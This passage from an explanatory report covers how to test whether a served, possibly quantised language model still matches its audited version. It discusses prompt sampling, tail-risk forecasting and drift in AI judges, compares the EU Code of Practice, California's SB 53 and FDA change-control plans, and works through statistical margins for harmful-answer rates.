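### Drawing prompts from real traffic

A random sample of a service's real prompts brings the density ratio close to 1, and nobody has to list the kinds of prompt in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method of this kind for forecasting how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave. The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software removed identifying details.

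The sample came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. For these uses the density ratio is infinite, so the forecasts apply to them only by assumption. Jones and colleagues also note that data from a trial release can't account for later changes in what people ask.

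Even if a comparison of 1.3 million conversations found no disagreements, there could still be up to about 2,300 in a billion conversations, by the rule of three. Dangerous requests may also be so rare in ordinary traffic that a random sample contains very few, so a tester needs a separate stratum for them.

A provider can also test a new version on live traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends sending it only 5% to 10% of requests at first, watching error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and restoring the old version if either gets worse. This can reveal problems that a prepared test missed, but it exposes some users to them.

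### Choosing prompts near a decision boundary

A tester with the audited checkpoint can find the prompts on which it is uncertain before querying the served model. Hua and colleagues found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, so these prompts reveal a difference with fewer queries. Border inputs, where the top two tokens are almost tied, are the extreme case.

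To estimate how often users will see a difference, the tester also has to include prompts the audited model is confident about, and weight the confident and uncertain groups by their shares of real use. Suppose the audited model is uncertain on 20% of real prompts, and the served model disagrees with it on 15% of those and 1% of the rest. The true disagreement rate is 3.8%, but a test with only uncertain prompts would give 15%. If the tester draws half the prompts from each group and weights the results, the estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample with about 60% more prompts.

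These prompts are best for detecting small shifts spread across the whole model, such as those from quantisation. They don't help much with a fault that affects only a certain kind of request if the audited model answers those requests confidently. Uncertainty is also harder to measure in long answers, since two replies can use different words and mean the same thing.

### Testing the same prompt many times

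A model that samples its replies at random may answer a prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. If it answers harmfully 1% of the time, the tester must run the prompt about 300 times to be 95% sure of seeing a harmful answer, by the rule of three.

Jones and colleagues use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p of a harmful reply, either by repeated sampling or from the model's log-probabilities. They then convert it to a score:

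ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is approximately linear in ψ. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts in a test each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 0.1% chance. If p is this minimum chance, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the minimum chance is 0.56% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts can therefore warn of a risky prompt that it probably didn't include.

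When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 prompts, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Most of their experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword, which is only a rough substitute for judging whole replies. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so the method addresses tests with too few prompts but not tests with poorly chosen ones.

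Repeating a test over time can show whether a provider has changed its model, but the AI judge scoring the answers may change too. Ferrara had Gemini score 150 answers again one day later. It dropped 24 of its 75 earlier findings that an answer endorsed a stereotype and added none. The likely cause was an automatic update to the program he used to access Gemini, after which the program added about 520 tokens before his instructions. In another set of answers, the share that Gemini scored as endorsing a stereotype fell from 12.5% to 8.5%, although the answers had not changed.

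Ferrara turned off automatic updates and rescored the affected comparisons in a single day. A tester who repeats a comparison every month similarly needs to have the judge rescore the audited checkpoint's answers each time, together with the served model's new ones.

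## What AI rules ask when a tested model is changed

Tests can measure how much a served model differs from the audited one, but someone must decide how large a difference calls for a new audit. The FDA publishes such limits for generic drugs. Current rules for general-purpose AI require developers to act after some changes to a model, but don't give a number for how large a change is allowed.

### The EU Code of Practice

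The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping people carry out biological attacks or large cyberattacks. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, sets out one way to meet those duties. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

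A company that signs the Code assesses a model's risks before release and reports the results to the EU's AI Office. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include material changes in the model's abilities or tendencies, the tools it can use, and how people use it. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

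Quantisation isn't among the examples, but the Code's definition of a model includes the versions that together create the risk, and specifically mentions versions in wide use. A compressed version that most customers use would therefore count. The company itself judges whether compression has materially changed the model, although the AI Office can ask for samples from its evaluations.

The Code also lets a company skip some work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company doesn't have to hire independent evaluators. The new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

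- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- On short benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill, its scores are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

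The benchmark condition limits only increases in scores, because a less capable model is usually less dangerous. Many quantised models would meet it easily, since compression tends to lower scores. But these benchmarks measure skills, so they wouldn't show whether a model had become more willing to answer harmful requests. The last condition covers safeguards, but only differences the company knows about, and a company that runs fewer tests will know of fewer differences.

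The phrase "margin of error" is also ambiguous. It normally means the imprecision of a measurement, which shrinks as the tester adds questions, while an equivalence margin stays fixed. With 200 questions and a churn of 14%, the 95% upper bound on a model's gain is 4.4 points above the observed gain. If the company dismissed any gain of that size as measurement error, it would dismiss larger increases in dangerous skills on a short benchmark than on a long one.

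The European Commission's text partly guards against this by telling companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Read strictly, this would require the upper confidence bound on any gain to be negligible, which would amount to a one-sided equivalence test. The Code doesn't give a number for either margin.

It does limit long chains of small changes by requiring the reference model to have gone through the full assessment itself, unless it was already on the market when the chapter came out. A similar ICH rule for drugs prevents companies from basing one waiver on another. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

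### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

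The law doesn't define a substantial modification. Instead, each large developer has to publish a framework describing how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". One developer could decide that quantisation never counts, and another that it counts if the refusal rate falls by two percentage points.

Developers must follow their own frameworks, so a company that published a numerical margin would be bound by it. The company could loosen the margin later, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives developers a reason to avoid numbers, because a precise rule is easier to break than a vague one.

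California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An increase in stereotyping after a model is quantised would not meet that definition. The EU Code is broader and lists discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk.

### The FDA's change control plans

For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can approve the test for a change before the manufacturer makes the change. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer can instead submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises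 the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The current 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts, but the details below are from the 2024 version.

The plan must state the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing it only with the most recent one would let small losses add up. If the margin were two points and each update lost 1.5, four updates could each pass and leave the device six points worse than the original. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

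In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. The manufacturer must show that false alarms fall significantly and that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies detected, stays within a "non-inferiority margin of z%" of the original's. A non-inferiority test is a one-sided equivalence test that rules out only a loss larger than the margin. The FDA leaves z blank because the device is hypothetical, but says a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible.

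In another example, which resembles moving a language model to new hardware, a manufacturer wants its software for analysing skin lesions to work on more smartphones. The phones' cameras must meet a minimum specification, and the software's performance on them must be "statistically equivalent to the baseline performance". The plan doesn't cover heat-sensing cameras, so adding one would require a new submission.

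Even a planned change can require a new submission if the manufacturer can't test it as agreed. In an example about ventilators, the manufacturer had to change the reference standard, the method for deciding the correct answer. A tester who replaces the AI judge between two evaluations of a language model has much the same problem.

The FDA's approach depends on the manufacturer predicting its changes. This would suit many changes to a served language model, since a provider usually knows in advance that it will want to run the model with fewer bits or on a new type of chip. It would work less well for new abilities. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for similar plans. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI before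 approval and monitor them afterwards.

| | What counts as a change | Who decides whether the old evidence still applies | Evidence required | Numerical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's Code | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | The company, which reports to the AI Office | A new assessment, or benchmarks and reasons for treating the model as similarly safe | None |
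| State of California's SB 53 | A substantial modification, which the law doesn't define | The developer, under its own published framework | Summaries of the risk assessments that its framework requires | None |
| FDA's change control plans | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The FDA approves the criteria, and the manufacturer applies them | The tests in the authorised plan | Set separately for each device |

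### Naming the model that was tested

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested. He proposes that evaluators state the precision and configuration of that version, which he calls "a small, cheap, and specific ask". He also wants any evaluation used for certification to include long, open-ended answers in more than one language.

He is more cautious about requiring a particular remedy, such as letting a model reason before it answers, because reasoning first didn't help every model family. He also doesn't expect better compression to reduce stereotypes by itself, because developers choose calibration text to preserve a model's abilities, not its fairness.

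The EU Code already requires part of what he proposes. A company's report must describe the versions it offers, any differences in risk between them, and how their evaluation scores compare. But this information goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. California's list of required facts doesn't include a model's precision.

Developers such as Anthropic may name the tested snapshot in their system cards, but a provider can serve the same snapshot at several levels of precision.

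Even a stated precision doesn't fully identify a model, since Singh's 4-bit versions of the same model got different scores. A developer could remove this ambiguity by publishing a hash of the tested file.

### The case against re-testing every build

Under the European Commission's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Suppose a developer offers a model at three levels of precision on three types of chip. If one team fully evaluated all nine combinations in turn, at 20 days each, it would need 180 business days, or about eight months, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

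Re-testing could also delay repairs. When Anthropic fixed the faults in its servers in 2025, the fixes changed the served model too. If the company had needed a full audit first, users would have had the faulty version for longer.

Under the Code, companies "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, and investigate further if the results are worrying. The suggested triggers include elapsed time, computing power and wider user access. A company could add a change of precision or hardware to its list and use an equivalence test as the lighter evaluation. It would then repeat the full audit only for versions that fail the test.

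### Deriving a margin from an audit

When an audit has a clear limit, the unused part of that limit can serve as the margin. Suppose a developer promises that its model will answer no more than 1.0% of a defined set of dangerous requests harmfully. In the audit, the model gives eight harmful answers to 2,400 randomly chosen requests, which is 0.33%. The 95% upper confidence bound is 0.6%, so

margin = 1.0% − 0.6% = 0.4 percentage points

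The developer has to use the upper bound here, not the observed rate. Subtracting the observed 0.33% would give a margin of 0.67 points, so if the audited model's true rate were 0.6%, the served model could reach 1.27% and still be within the margin.

The test only needs to check for an increase in harmful answers, because a decrease wouldn't break the promise. The auditor sends a new random sample of requests to both models and counts those that only the served model answers harmfully. The true increase in the harmful rate can't exceed the true share of such requests, since improvements on other requests would only reduce it. If there are none in a sample of 750, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the increase.

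The served model would fail that test if it gave a single new harmful answer. A less strict version uses 1,940 requests and allows up to three new harmful answers. If the true share of new harmful answers is 0.1%, the served model has about an 87% chance of passing this version.

The developer's conclusion depends on two claims, each with a 5% risk of error:

- The audited model's rate is at most 0.6%.
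- The served model adds less than 0.4 points.

If both are true, the served model's rate is below 1.0%. The risk that at least one is false is at most

5% + 5% = 10%

so the developer can claim only 90% confidence that it is keeping its promise. Unlike in the FDA's test for generic drugs, both errors are possible here, because the audit could underestimate the original rate and the comparison could also miss an increase.

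To claim 95% confidence, the developer can allow each step a 2.5% risk of error. The audit's upper bound then rises to 0.66% and the margin shrinks to 0.34 percentage points. The auditor would need about 1,080 requests without a new harmful answer, instead of 750.

A larger audit leaves more room for later changes. If the auditor had tested 9,600 requests and found the same rate of 0.33%, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.45% and the margin 0.55 points. A developer that expects to release many versions therefore has a reason to pay for a larger audit at the start.

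The auditor could also ignore the original model and count the served model's harmful answers. If at most five of its answers to 1,060 random requests are harmful, its harmful-answer rate is below 1.0% with 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 0.33% would pass about 85% of the time. This test takes fewer requests than the forgiving comparison and has only one error rate.

Direct counting is also safer when answers vary from run to run, because an exact copy of the audited model might answer harmfully on a request that the original happened to refuse, which the comparison would count as a new harmful answer. The comparison works best when both models nearly always give the same kind of answer to the same request, because it leaves out the harmful answers that the audit already took into account.
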